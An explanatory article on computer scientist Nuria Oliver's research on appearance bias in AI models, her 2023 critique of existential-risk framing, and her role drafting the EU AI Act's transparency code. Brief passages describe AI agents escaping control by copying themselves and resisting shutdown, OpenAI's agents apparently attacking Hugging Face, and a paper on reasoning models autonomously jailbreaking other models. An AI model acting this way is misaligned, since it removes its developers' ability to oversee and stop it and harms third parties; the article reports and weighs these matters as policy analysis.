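# Nuria Oliver on AI risk and regulation

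## Who Nuria Oliver is and which harms she studies

Nuria Oliver is a Spanish computer scientist who builds models of human behaviour and studies how artificial intelligence affects people. She directs ELLIS Alicante, a non-profit research foundation in her home city. She is also vice-president of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of machine-learning researchers. In 2023 she argued publicly that talk of AI ending humanity distracts from harms already happening. Since then she has helped shape the European Union's rules on AI transparency, and she advises on an international report that treats loss of control over AI as a serious question. How consistent these positions are depends largely on what she counts as harm, which is clearest from her research.

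### Career and public roles

Oliver earned a degree in telecommunications engineering in Madrid in 1994 and a doctorate at the MIT Media Lab in 2000, with a thesis on statistical models of how people behave alone and with one another. She then spent seven years at Microsoft Research and nine at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, where she used mobile phones to sense human activity. From 2017 she ran data science research at Vodafone. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, she says she has built smart rooms, clothes, cars and phones, as well as systems that recognise human behaviour.

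One paper from Oliver's years at Telefónica describes an attempt to predict crime from demographic and mobile phone data. It won a ten-year impact award in 2024, according to ELLIS Alicante's *2024 Annual Report*. Oliver therefore has first-hand experience of behavioural prediction, and some of the systems she now wants to constrain closely resemble ones she designed.

Oliver helped found ELLIS in 2018, and by 2024 it had 41 units in 16 European countries and Israel. Most units are part of established institutions such as Oxford or ETH Zurich, but ELLIS Alicante, which she co-founded in 2020, was set up from scratch and works only on what it calls ethical, responsible and human-centred AI. King Felipe VI presented her with Spain's highest scientific distinction in May 2026, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver receives the 2025 National Research Award* (2026). She still held the vice-presidency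 that July, when ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver brings ELLIS Europe's vision of scientific excellence* (2026) announced her part in a science-policy forum in Brussels.

Three public roles bear on AI policy. All of them appear in Fundación Banco Sabadell's *CV* of Oliver, which dates from 2025:

- Spain's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (in post by 2025);
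- the only independent board member of AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising artificial intelligence (in post by 2025);
- chair, from 2024, of the transparency working group for the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that shows makers of general-purpose AI how to meet their legal duties.

### Four terms

People who argue about AI risk often conflate several ideas, including existential risk and present harms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Examples include an engineered virus that killed everyone, or a world dictatorship that AI surveillance kept in place permanently, even if nobody died. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as when a hospital's software assigns Black patients less care than equally sick white patients.

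General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft a letter, translate it and write computer code. A program that only scores loan applications is not general-purpose AI. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control, and that control is hard or impossible to regain. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to servers its developer cannot find and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down.

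The terms overlap. A system that escaped its developer's control might do only limited damage, so loss of control is not necessarily existential, and a general-purpose model can discriminate today as easily as a loan-scoring program can. ELLIS Alicante's list of ethical challenges in current AI consists of present harms: discrimination, privacy violations, opacity, misinformation and the subliminal manipulation of behaviour.

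### Beauty filters and the halo effect

People tend to judge good-looking strangers as more intelligent and trustworthy than plain ones. Psychologists call this the attractiveness halo effect, and it matters because looks are a poor guide to either trait. Oliver's group used beauty filters, phone software that smooths skin and reshapes the eyes, nose and chin, to test the effect with two versions of the same person.

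Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, took 462 portraits from two research databases and ran each through a filter from a selfie app with over 500 million downloads. They asked 2,748 people online to rate ten faces each for attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness on seven-point scales. Half the faces each rater saw were filtered. No rater saw the same person both ways, and nobody told the raters about the filter.

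The filter raised the median attractiveness rating for 96.1% of the faces and lowered it for none, and the average rose from 3.57 to 5.01. Ratings for the other four traits also rose, so the same people looked more intelligent and more trustworthy after a change unrelated to either trait.

Less predictably, the halo effect weakened for some traits. Each extra point of attractiveness went with a 0.30-point higher intelligence rating among unfiltered faces, but only 0.12 among filtered ones. Attractiveness accounted for about 33% of the variation in intelligence ratings without the filter and under 4% with it. The slope for trustworthiness fell only from 0.20 to 0.17, and the slope for sociability hardly changed. Gulati and colleagues attribute the weakening to saturation, meaning that past a certain point, more attractiveness no longer raises the other ratings. They suggest that filters could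 therefore reduce the bias. That is a generous reading, because filters may reduce the bias among people who use them, but anyone who doesn't will presumably look worse by comparison.

Raters judged women's faces more attractive than men's but less intelligent, and the intelligence gap widened with the filter on. The paper also reports that men judged women less intelligent with the filter than without it. This claim is less reliable, because the researchers fitted separate scales to the filtered and unfiltered ratings and call pairwise comparisons between the two inappropriate.

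This is limited evidence of harm. It shows that a very common type of software changes the first impression strangers form of a person. But 2,291 of the raters were white, and about nine in ten lived in Britain or the United States. They looked at still photographs and made no decisions about the people in them. The effect might or might not persist for an interviewer who has a CV and half an hour of conversation.

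### The same bias in AI models

In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) then replaced the human raters with seven open multimodal models, which are language models that accept pictures as well as text. They showed the models the same 924 images. Each prompt paired one face with a forced choice, such as whether the person was confident or insecure. There were 91 choices: 39 about jobs, 41 about traits and 11 about conditions such as wealth or immigration status. The researchers varied the order of the options and ran everything three times, for a total of over seven million prompts.

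They then checked, for each choice, whether a model's answers about the filtered faces differed from its answers about the unfiltered ones by more than chance would allow (p < 0.01). On average across the models, the answers differed in 83.8% of the choices, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For the 33 choices between a good trait and a bad one, the average was 92.6%, and in nearly all of those the models gave the good trait to the filtered face. (The abstract gives 86.2% and 94.8%, but the lower figures match the model-by-model results.)

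These percentages measure how often looks made a detectable difference, not how large the difference was. An 84% rate does not mean that a model would prefer the better-looking candidate 84% of the time. With 462 faces on each side, even a fairly small difference can be detected.

The test also differs from any real use. The models were small, at 4 to 13 billion parameters, and the licences on the photographs ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4. The forced choice excluded the sensible answer, that a photograph cannot show whether someone is honest. The researchers argue that people who use these models expect a response, so any bias will come out regardless. That is fair, but a hiring system would normally have more information than a face. The researchers' example of AI in recruitment, a 2019 news story about Unilever's job interviews, is older than all seven models. The study establishes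 a tendency that could do damage in a hiring tool, but it does not document anyone losing a job because of it.

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, turned to models that make pictures. They generated 26,400 faces with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using prompts that combined a race, a gender and an adjective such as "intelligent" or "untrustworthy". Software converted each face into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists gives a rough measure of how different the faces are. For each adjective and group, the researchers calculated:

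L = (average distance to "unattractive" faces) − (average distance to "attractive" faces)

A positive L means that the faces are closer to the attractive ones. Across the demographic groups, L was positive for positive adjectives such as "intelligent" and negative for negative ones, and every value was statistically significant except the one for sociable Asian men.

In the second half of the paper, Doh and colleagues gave the faces to three widely used programs that guess a person's gender. On pictures from the older generator, InsightFace correctly labelled 84.8% of the "happy" women but only 28.5% of the "unhappy" ones. For DeepFace, the figures were 68.7% and 11.3%. DeepFace labelled almost all the men correctly, whatever the adjective. With the newer generator, InsightFace recognised just 1% of "unhappy" Black women as women.

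The study takes the "correct" gender from the word in the prompt, so if the generator drew an unhappy woman who looked like a man, the mismatch would count as the classifier's error. The results from the third program, FairFace, partly answer this objection, because it got 91.3% of the older generator's "unhappy" women right. Most of the pictures must have been recognisable, so much of the failure is due to the other two programs. Still, the faces are synthetic, and no human checked whether the "attractive" ones were attractive. Evidence of a real system misreading a real woman, at a border gate or a bank, would be stronger, and the study has none.

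The group has found a similar pattern in text. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language Corpora*, counted references to men and women in four Spanish-English benchmarks and five collections of Valencian text, and found far more to men. The imbalance carried over into what models wrote, but a small amount of extra training on text skewed toward women reduced it. This is the only one of the four papers that tests a fix on a model.

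Oliver also studies harms other than bias. Her publication list, on ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver* page, includes a March 2026 paper on how language models handle mental-health crises, where a bad answer can hurt someone directly. It also includes *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, which she published with Thilo Hagendorff and Erik Derner in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. The paper is about AI systems that jailbreak models, or get them to ignore their safety rules, on their own. This subject interests people who worry about loss of control at least as much as people who worry about discrimination.

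### The FATEN principles

Oliver groups her principles for responsible AI under the acronym FATEN, in which most letters stand for more than one principle. She set them out in July 2023 in *Ethical, responsible artificial intelligence for the common good*, an essay for a Barcelona City Council magazine, and describes them as an extension of the four basic principles of medical ethics.

F stands for fairness, meaning freedom from discrimination, and covers the studies of faces. Oliver traces unfair results to biased data, a poor choice of algorithm or a biased reading of the output, and she cites known cases in criminal justice, credit, hiring, education and health care.

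A stands for autonomy, the freedom to choose one's own thoughts and actions. Oliver worries that companies can model a person's tastes and weaknesses and use the model to steer that person without their noticing, and she thinks they probably do so already. ELLIS Alicante has studied one part of this by testing whether ChatGPT can infer users' personalities from what they write. A also stands for accountability, which means being clear about who answers for a system's effects, and for augmentation, the idea that AI should support human decisions and not replace the people who make them.

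T stands for trust, which Oliver says requires competence, reliability over time, and honesty. She derives transparency from honesty, meaning that a non-expert should be able to observe and understand how a system reaches its decisions. This standard is demanding, since few specialists could claim to understand a large neural network in that sense. Oliver applies it above all to systems with social impact.

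E stands for "bEneficence" and equity. Under beneficence she includes environmental impact, diversity in the teams that build AI, and the truthfulness of content now that software can fake a voice or a video. Her concern under equity is the market power of American and Chinese technology companies, which hold much of the behavioural data that could serve the public. Harm in this sense doesn't require a faulty output, since a perfectly accurate system could still fail on equity if it left wealth and data in very few hands.

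N stands for non-maleficence, or doing no harm, which includes privacy, data security, reliability and prudence. Oliver calls it imperative to verify the safety of AI models, particularly deep neural networks, before deployment. Someone who feared loss of control could accept that requirement as written.

Oliver opens the essay with global challenges that "put our very existence as a species in jeopardy", and presents AI as something people need to meet them. She also asks whether algorithmic decisions will be beyond our control. Her remedies are outside oversight bodies, ethics committees, open code and regulation, which suggests that she is thinking more of unaccountable companies than of uncontrollable machines. She closes by urging readers to "rise above apocalyptic sensationalism" and concentrate on the abuses of the companies behind AI, a case she also made in her newspaper writing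 that year.

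## Her 2023 case against the existential-risk framing

Oliver's newspaper writing in 2023 responded to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter, published in March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not act quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, while developers helped policymakers speed up regulation. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now chairs the report that Oliver advises on, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

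### The El País article

Five weeks later, Oliver (2023) answered the letter in *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Spanish daily El País. She agreed that governing AI was "a priority and a necessity", but objected to the institute's motives and its focus on existential risk.

She first objects to the phrase "more powerful". OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4 that outsiders did not know what it could do, so they could hardly tell what would count as more powerful. Her objection is fair. The institute could have set the limit by the amount of computing used in a training run, which a regulator can estimate in advance, and the EU AI Act later included a threshold of that kind. But OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4 either, so nobody could have used GPT-4 as a benchmark without the company's help.

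Her complaint about the timetable is weaker. She calls it impossible to develop AI governance in six months when Europe had already spent more than two years on the AI Act. She was right about the pace, since the Act became law only in 2024. But the institute had asked for a pause of at least six months, and it wanted policymakers to work faster during that time, not to finish. If laws take years and new models take months, that could equally support a longer pause.

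In the article, Oliver mainly attacks longtermism, which she sees as the thinking behind the letter. Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. They reason that people who live centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some present choices, most obviously those about preventing extinction, will affect them all. The philosopher William MacAskill defends this version in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Many longtermists come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good.

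Oliver says longtermists think of progress as creating trillions of digital "post-humans" inside a huge computer simulation, and colonising space with the help of an all-powerful friendly AI. She calls this vision dangerous because it justifies neglecting poverty and inequality as long as they don't threaten that future. Few longtermists would accept this as a definition of their view, and effective altruists have spent heavily on malaria nets for people alive today.

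Her picture of longtermism has some basis in the literature, though. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many simulated people the resources of nearby galaxies could support. In a 2019 working paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when judging an action, one can often ignore its effects over the first hundred years, at least to begin with. Someone who knew longtermism only from those two papers might picture it much as Oliver does.

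Her last objection is that the letter passes over the real damage. She lists nine problems that she thinks should come first:

- the violation of privacy, and the use of huge amounts of data without explicit consent, which may infringe the intellectual property of the people who created it;
- the exploitation of annotators, who label training data and correct models, often in poorer countries and for very low pay;
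- algorithmic bias and discrimination, which perpetuate and even worsen stereotypes and oppression;
- the lack of transparency in models and in how people use them;
- the large carbon footprint of big neural networks;
- the subliminal manipulation of human behaviour by algorithms;
- the untruthfulness of generative systems, which invent text, pictures, audio and video with no counterpart in reality;
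- the fragility of large models, which make mistakes and fall for deception;
- the concentration of power in a few companies and their billionaire owners or investors.

The studies of faces described earlier fall under just one of these nine headings.

Oliver says that all of these issues are "noticeably absent" from the letter. That is true of discrimination, privacy, annotators' pay and carbon, but too strong for several of the others. The institute opened the letter with questions about machines flooding the public with propaganda and untruth, and it asked developers to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust. It also said that unelected technology leaders should not decide how far AI goes. The letter also includes a harm missing from Oliver's list, the loss of jobs to automation.

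Oliver and the institute agree on more than her tone suggests. The institute complained of an "out-of-control race" between labs. Oliver writes that society never agreed to a race for AI, and that mass deployment without regulation is an immense social experiment. She blames companies for their decisions and institutions for failing to react in time. She objects mainly to who was running the race, while the institute feared what it would produce. Near the end, she urges readers not to let others, "humans or algorithms", decide their future. This is the closest she comes in the article to treating loss of control as her own concern.

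### The joint ELLIS article

In June 2023 Oliver returned to the subject in *Is AI really an existential risk for humanity?*, an article she wrote with Schölkopf and five other members of the ELLIS board for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. A second open statement, published on 30 May, had already listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

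The joint article is milder. The seven signers say they do not want to antagonise anyone, and that it isn't their place to tell people not to worry about "the more exotic risks". They want to put those risks into perspective, particularly while governments consider regulation with advice from technology companies. They leave out longtermism and the billionaires. It is hard to know how far Oliver's opinion had softened. In July she again warned readers against apocalyptic sensationalism under her own name, so the milder tone probably came partly from her co-signers.

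The list of harms is almost the same, but the signers added job displacement, which brings it to ten items. They also moved manipulation from sixth place to first, dropped the word "subliminal" and put new emphasis on false information, public opinion and elections.

The joint article adds an argument about priorities. The signers accept that existential risks are real, and name asteroid impacts, nuclear war and the destruction of a livable planet as examples. But they think the "remote possibility" of an uncontrolled superintelligence needs context. They point to problems that super AI did not cause: about 3.6 billion people are highly vulnerable to climate change, roughly a billion live on less than a dollar a day, and conflict affects two billion.

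Biased algorithms also caused little or none of the severe danger people face today. If priorities depend on how many people are in severe danger now, most of the ten AI harms would also rank below hunger and war. The argument is at least as strong against spending on AI problems in general as it is against worrying about superintelligence. It also depends on how unlikely the "remote" risk is, and the signers give no estimate. A one-in-a-billion risk of extinction would call for a very different response than a one-in-fifty risk.

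The signers also sort AI into three levels. Narrow AI performs specific tasks, general AI would match human intelligence across a wide range of tasks, and super AI would exceed it in all of them. They class all existing systems, including ChatGPT, as narrow. That label already fit ChatGPT poorly, since it could write a poem, explain a contract and debug code, and the EU law that Oliver later worked on treats the models behind such chatbots as general-purpose. The classification made dangerous systems look further away than they were.

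### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

Both articles rest on the empirical claim that attention to existential risk comes at the expense of attention to the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on members of the public. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then answered questions about what worried them.

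The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more. These results count against the ELLIS signers' impression that fears of speculative threats dominated public perception, and the experiment is the best direct test of the distraction claim so far.

Still, the survey experiment tests the claim in the setting where it was least likely to hold. Respondents can say they are very worried about both kinds of risk, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon can't hold two hearings, and a research funder can't spend the same euro on bias and on containment. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than months of news coverage. A survey experiment cannot show what lawmakers would have discussed, or where grants would have gone, if nobody had published the letter.

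Newspapers are an intermediate case, because their space is limited too. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, collected 2,705 articles on AI from six Spanish news outlets, including El País, for the year from December 2022. They picked out passages containing the word "risk" and sorted about 550 statements by who or what was in danger. Civilisation and humanity had the largest share, 27.7%, just ahead of individuals, with 26.5%. The economy had 17.9%, and the environment, which is on both of Oliver's lists, had 0.9%.

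Existential risk was therefore the largest single topic but well short of a majority. It surged around particular events: civilisation and humanity accounted for 31 of 69 mentions in May 2023, the month of the extinction statement, and 42 of 100 in November, when Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit. Without those two months and April, the first full month after the pause letter, its share for the year was about 18%.

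There is only weak evidence that the surges pushed other risks out. Between April and May, mentions of civilisation and humanity rose from 25 to 31 while mentions of risks to individuals fell from 24 to 17, as Oliver would predict, but the numbers are tiny and the total also fell. García-Orosa and colleagues found that risks to individuals and the economy were a constant presence over the whole year.

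Their category for civilisation overstates how much the press wrote about extinction, because it also includes autonomous weapons, disinformation campaigns and espionage. Their search for the word "risk" would also miss a report about something like a welfare algorithm that has already cut off the wrong families, because a journalist would probably call that a scandal. Coverage of present harms may therefore be larger than the study suggests.

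A stronger claim, related to Oliver's, is that companies promote talk of extinction on purpose to keep regulators away from their current products. García-Orosa and colleagues think some company representatives could be doing this. Their evidence is that journalists and experts said so in the articles, which shows that the suspicion was common but not that it was correct. Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, voiced a version of it. He thought companies gained from a split between people who worry about equity and people who worry about extinction, because the split helped them avoid regulation. If he was right, an article attacking the letter also helped the companies.

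The evidence on lawmakers is mixed. The November summit concentrated on risks such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, which supports Oliver's claim. Yet after a year of headlines about extinction, the EU passed an AI Act that deals with discrimination and manipulation. The Act is a weak test, though, because the EU had a draft before the letter appeared. Neither study has data on funding, where rivalry may matter most. Oliver seems to be wrong about what the public worries about, and her claim about institutions remains unproven.

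### Does the longtermist link count against the letter?

The truth of a claim about what AI might do doesn't depend on what its author believes about digital post-humans. The institute's worldview is still a reason to check its claims more carefully, and perhaps to distrust its sense of proportion. Signatories didn't have to share that worldview, since a person can want to prevent extinction purely for the sake of people who are alive now. Oliver's approach could also be used against her. She directs a foundation that studies present harms, so a hostile reader could say that she has a professional interest in ranking them first.

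Oliver's criticism of longtermism is relevant if the probability of AI killing everyone is very small, and nearly irrelevant otherwise. If the chance is 1%, the expected toll among the eight billion people alive today is 80 million deaths, which is reason enough to take the risk seriously without a theory about future generations. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, and the case for putting this risk ahead of poverty depends on counting the enormous number of people who might otherwise live later. In El País, Oliver treats the risk as hypothetical but doesn't show that it is small enough for her criticism to apply.

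### Is loss of control still hypothetical?

In May 2023 Oliver wrote of a "hypothetical superhuman and uncontrolled AI". That was a reasonable description when most chatbots only answered questions. By September 2026 the Spanish debate had moved to agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf with less supervision. *La inteligencia artificial «se nos va de las manos»* (Jijón, 2026) gives an example from Spain's data protection agency, in which an agent planning a trip can open the user's calendar, compare flights, contact the airline and, with permission, pay.

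In *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, Villarreal (2026) mentions an incident more serious than an agent booking the wrong flight, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform. Several chief executives of AI companies were themselves asking for a slowdown.

Oliver and two other Spanish AI researchers briefed journalists on 18 September 2026. According to SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), Ramón López de Mántaras, the founder of a public AI research institute, attributed the warnings of extinction to marketing, distraction and an attempt to dodge responsibility. Senén Barro, of the University of Santiago de Compostela, saw no basis for saying that an existential risk was close, but thought AI had become capable and autonomous enough to justify concern about cybersecurity.

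Oliver said the tools are already dangerous, and not only because people can deliberately use them for cyberattacks. The hardest part, she said, is that models can behave this way "in an unforeseen and unpredictable manner". Agencia SINC, a science news service, reported that the three experts regard apocalyptic talk as a smokescreen and want to hold developers legally liable for what it called "cybercrimes" by their models. Because that summary combines the views of three speakers, it is weak evidence of what Oliver herself now thinks about extinction.

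None of the nine harms she listed in El País was an AI system attacking something unprompted. The closest was fragility, by which she meant models that make mistakes or can be tricked. In 2026 she described unprompted attacks as a present danger. She had good reason to, because she had just published a paper on AI models that get other models to break their safety rules.

The attack on Hugging Face was far from an extinction event. It may not have been a full loss of control either, since Villarreal calls the agents' actions only apparently uncontrollable. But OpenAI's agents did attack another company, so this kind of failure is no longer hypothetical. The disagreement now is about how much worse such failures could get as models improve. That is a question about probabilities and engineering, and calling the worry science fiction doesn't answer it.

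Oliver could reasonably reply that the attack did not require a superintelligence and can be explained without longtermism. A private company built agents whose actions seemed to be beyond anyone's control, and those agents targeted another company. That is very close to the unregulated experiment she described in El País, and outside oversight and legal liability are sensible responses to it. On this reading, she was right to insist that the danger lay with real companies and existing systems, and the people who talked about distant superintelligence were focused on the wrong danger.

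In July 2023 Oliver wanted developers to verify that models are safe before deployment. Such a check could easily miss behaviour that nobody foresees, which is a problem for her proposal because she herself used the word "unpredictable". The pause letter, though vague, asked labs to stop earlier, at training.

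## Her work on the EU AI Act and its transparency rules

Most duties under the EU AI Act begin when a company puts an AI product on the European market or an organisation starts to use one. The Act does not stop anyone from training a model, so it is closer to the checks Oliver wanted before deployment than to the pause. She contributed after lawmakers finished the text in 2024, helping to write a code that shows companies what they must record about their models and who may see those records.

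### The duties in force in December 2026

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans the worst, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan, and the companies behind it must meet standards for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to be open with users, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act adds no new duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

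General-purpose AI fits this scale badly, because the same model can run a recipe app or a recruitment tool. Lawmakers therefore set separate duties for the makers of such models, who must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most advanced models, called models with systemic risk, must also look for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

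An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some duties and added a ban. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. In early December the position is as follows:

- All nine bans apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* page dates eight of them to February 2025. The ninth, on AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, began this month.
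- Makers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. For models released before then, they have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.
- Companies have had to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes since August 2026. Those with older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported.
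- High-risk duties do not apply yet. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products.

The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later it sent companies its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

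The delay affects rules on the harms that Oliver's group studies most. Duties for the largest models are enforceable today, but those for hiring software, originally due in August 2026, have been delayed by a year. Officially, lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards before the requirements began, though someone who thinks extreme risks crowd out present harms might take the delay as confirmation. Older discrimination laws still apply to employers who use such software.

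### Who wrote which part of the Code

The Act describes the duties of model makers only in general terms, and the Code of Practice explains them in more detail. The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session in autumn 2024, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Europe gathers global experts to draft ‘Code of Practice’ for AI* (2024). The drafters planned to finish in April 2025, but the Commission published the final version on 10 July.

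Oliver's CV lists her as chair of the transparency working group, which is a fair description of her work but not her exact title. She was officially Co-Chair of Working Group 1, which handled both transparency and copyright. She and the other co-chair, the German copyright law specialist Alexander Peukert, divided the work in the final text. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), on which the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair, sets out the documentation rules. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) covers copyright.

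Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake led the groups behind the third chapter, on safety and security. It applies only to makers of models with systemic risk. They must assess four dangers in particular, which do not include discrimination: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Oliver did not write that chapter, but she put her name to the joint *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), which presented all the parts together in March 2025. The draft already included loss of control among the risks to assess and required companies to take it seriously. Because it was a joint draft, it is weak evidence of how likely she thinks loss of control is.

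### What companies must record

A company that signs the transparency chapter must have its documentation ready when it puts a model on the market. It must keep the documentation current, protect it from unintended changes and store old versions for ten years after the model's release. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

The chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which companies may replace with their own document containing the same information. The form has rows for the model's design, licence, uses, training, data and energy consumption. Crosses beside the rows show which answers are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for "downstream providers", the firms that build products on the model.

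Those firms should receive their share without asking. They can also request more if they need it to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act, and the maker normally has 14 days to answer. Regulators receive information only after the AI Office requests it. The request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary. National authorities have to go through the AI Office.

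The documentation form in Oliver and Bommasani's chapter has no column for the public, and the chapter only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information. The public does get a separate summary of training content. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025) repeats the Act's instruction that this summary should be comprehensive in scope "rather than technically detailed".

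Suppose a company releases a text model with 73 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. It trained the model on 5.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, using 1,000 chips for 70 days and 2,200 megawatt-hours of electricity. A common rule of thumb gives the computation:

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (7.3 × 10¹⁰) × (5.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a quarter of the threshold for systemic risk, so the ordinary duties apply. Under the rules in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the three audiences would get different versions of the same facts:

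| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Amount of training data | 5.2 × 10¹² tokens | 5 × 10¹² tokens | Nothing |
| Training time | 70 days; 70,000 chip-days | 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training computation | 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations | Nothing |
| Training energy | 2,200 MWh | 2,200 MWh | Nothing |
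| Data cleaning and filtering | Description | Description | Description |
| Steps against bias in the data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Intended uses | Description | Description | Description |

The row on bias is the strangest, because a firm that builds a recruitment tool on this model would learn how the maker filtered the data but not what the maker did about bias. The firm could ask, and would have a good argument that it needs the answer to understand the model's limits. It could also argue that it needs the answer to comply with the Act, but that argument is weaker while the duties for hiring software are on hold.

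### Which harms documentation can reduce

Documentation helps most with opacity, one of the nine harms Oliver listed in 2023. The AI Office can now demand the figures that OpenAI did not publish for GPT-4, such as model size and training computation, and can fine a company that gives false ones. These figures are still far from the transparency for non-experts that her FATEN principles require, because a parameter count, for example, doesn't explain why a bank refused someone a loan.

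For several other harms, the form requires companies to describe what they do but not to improve it. Companies must describe their methods for addressing bias in the training data, "if any", in a recommended 200 words. A company that had done nothing could say so and still complete the row. The form also has no row for tests of the model's answers, so it could have been filled in correctly for all seven models that judged people more favourably after a beauty filter was applied.

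The rules cover privacy and intellectual property a little better. A model's maker must explain how it obtained its data, how it acquired the rights to data from third parties and what it did to detect unlawful use of personal data. The rules cover annotators only indirectly, through a requirement to describe the "methods and resources" behind the labelling, which a company could meet without mentioning wages. Makers must tell regulators how much energy training used, but not the emissions, which depend on the source of the electricity. For everyday use, they must report only the computation needed for a benchmark task, so the total environmental footprint of a popular chatbot stays unknown.

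Documentation can do very little about manipulation, invented content or the power of a few large companies. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation and its labelling rules deal with the first two. Better information may help a small firm choose between large suppliers, but the firm will still depend on one of them.

The form would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents either. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The form has no row for incident reports, which belong to the safety and security chapter.

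### Objections to the Code

Twenty-one companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta is not among them. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

The second charge is weak against Oliver's chapter. Nearly every row of the form restates an item from the Act's annexes, and the main additions are practical, such as the 14-day deadline. In their introductory note, Oliver and Bommasani present the form as a convenient way to find existing requirements in one place. They also stress trade secrets and limits on what regulators may request. Little of this resembles her attack on billionaires in El País, perhaps because companies could refuse to sign.

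The complaint about uncertainty has more merit. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the chapter includes the same caveat. The Commission replies that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in some other way. These claims can both be true, because a signatory knows what the regulator expects but has no immunity.

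Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation. Musk had signed the pause letter, and his company accepted the rules on extreme risks but rejected those on documentation and copyright, a very clear example of what Oliver had complained about. xAI is still bound by the law and must show by other means that it meets the same duties.

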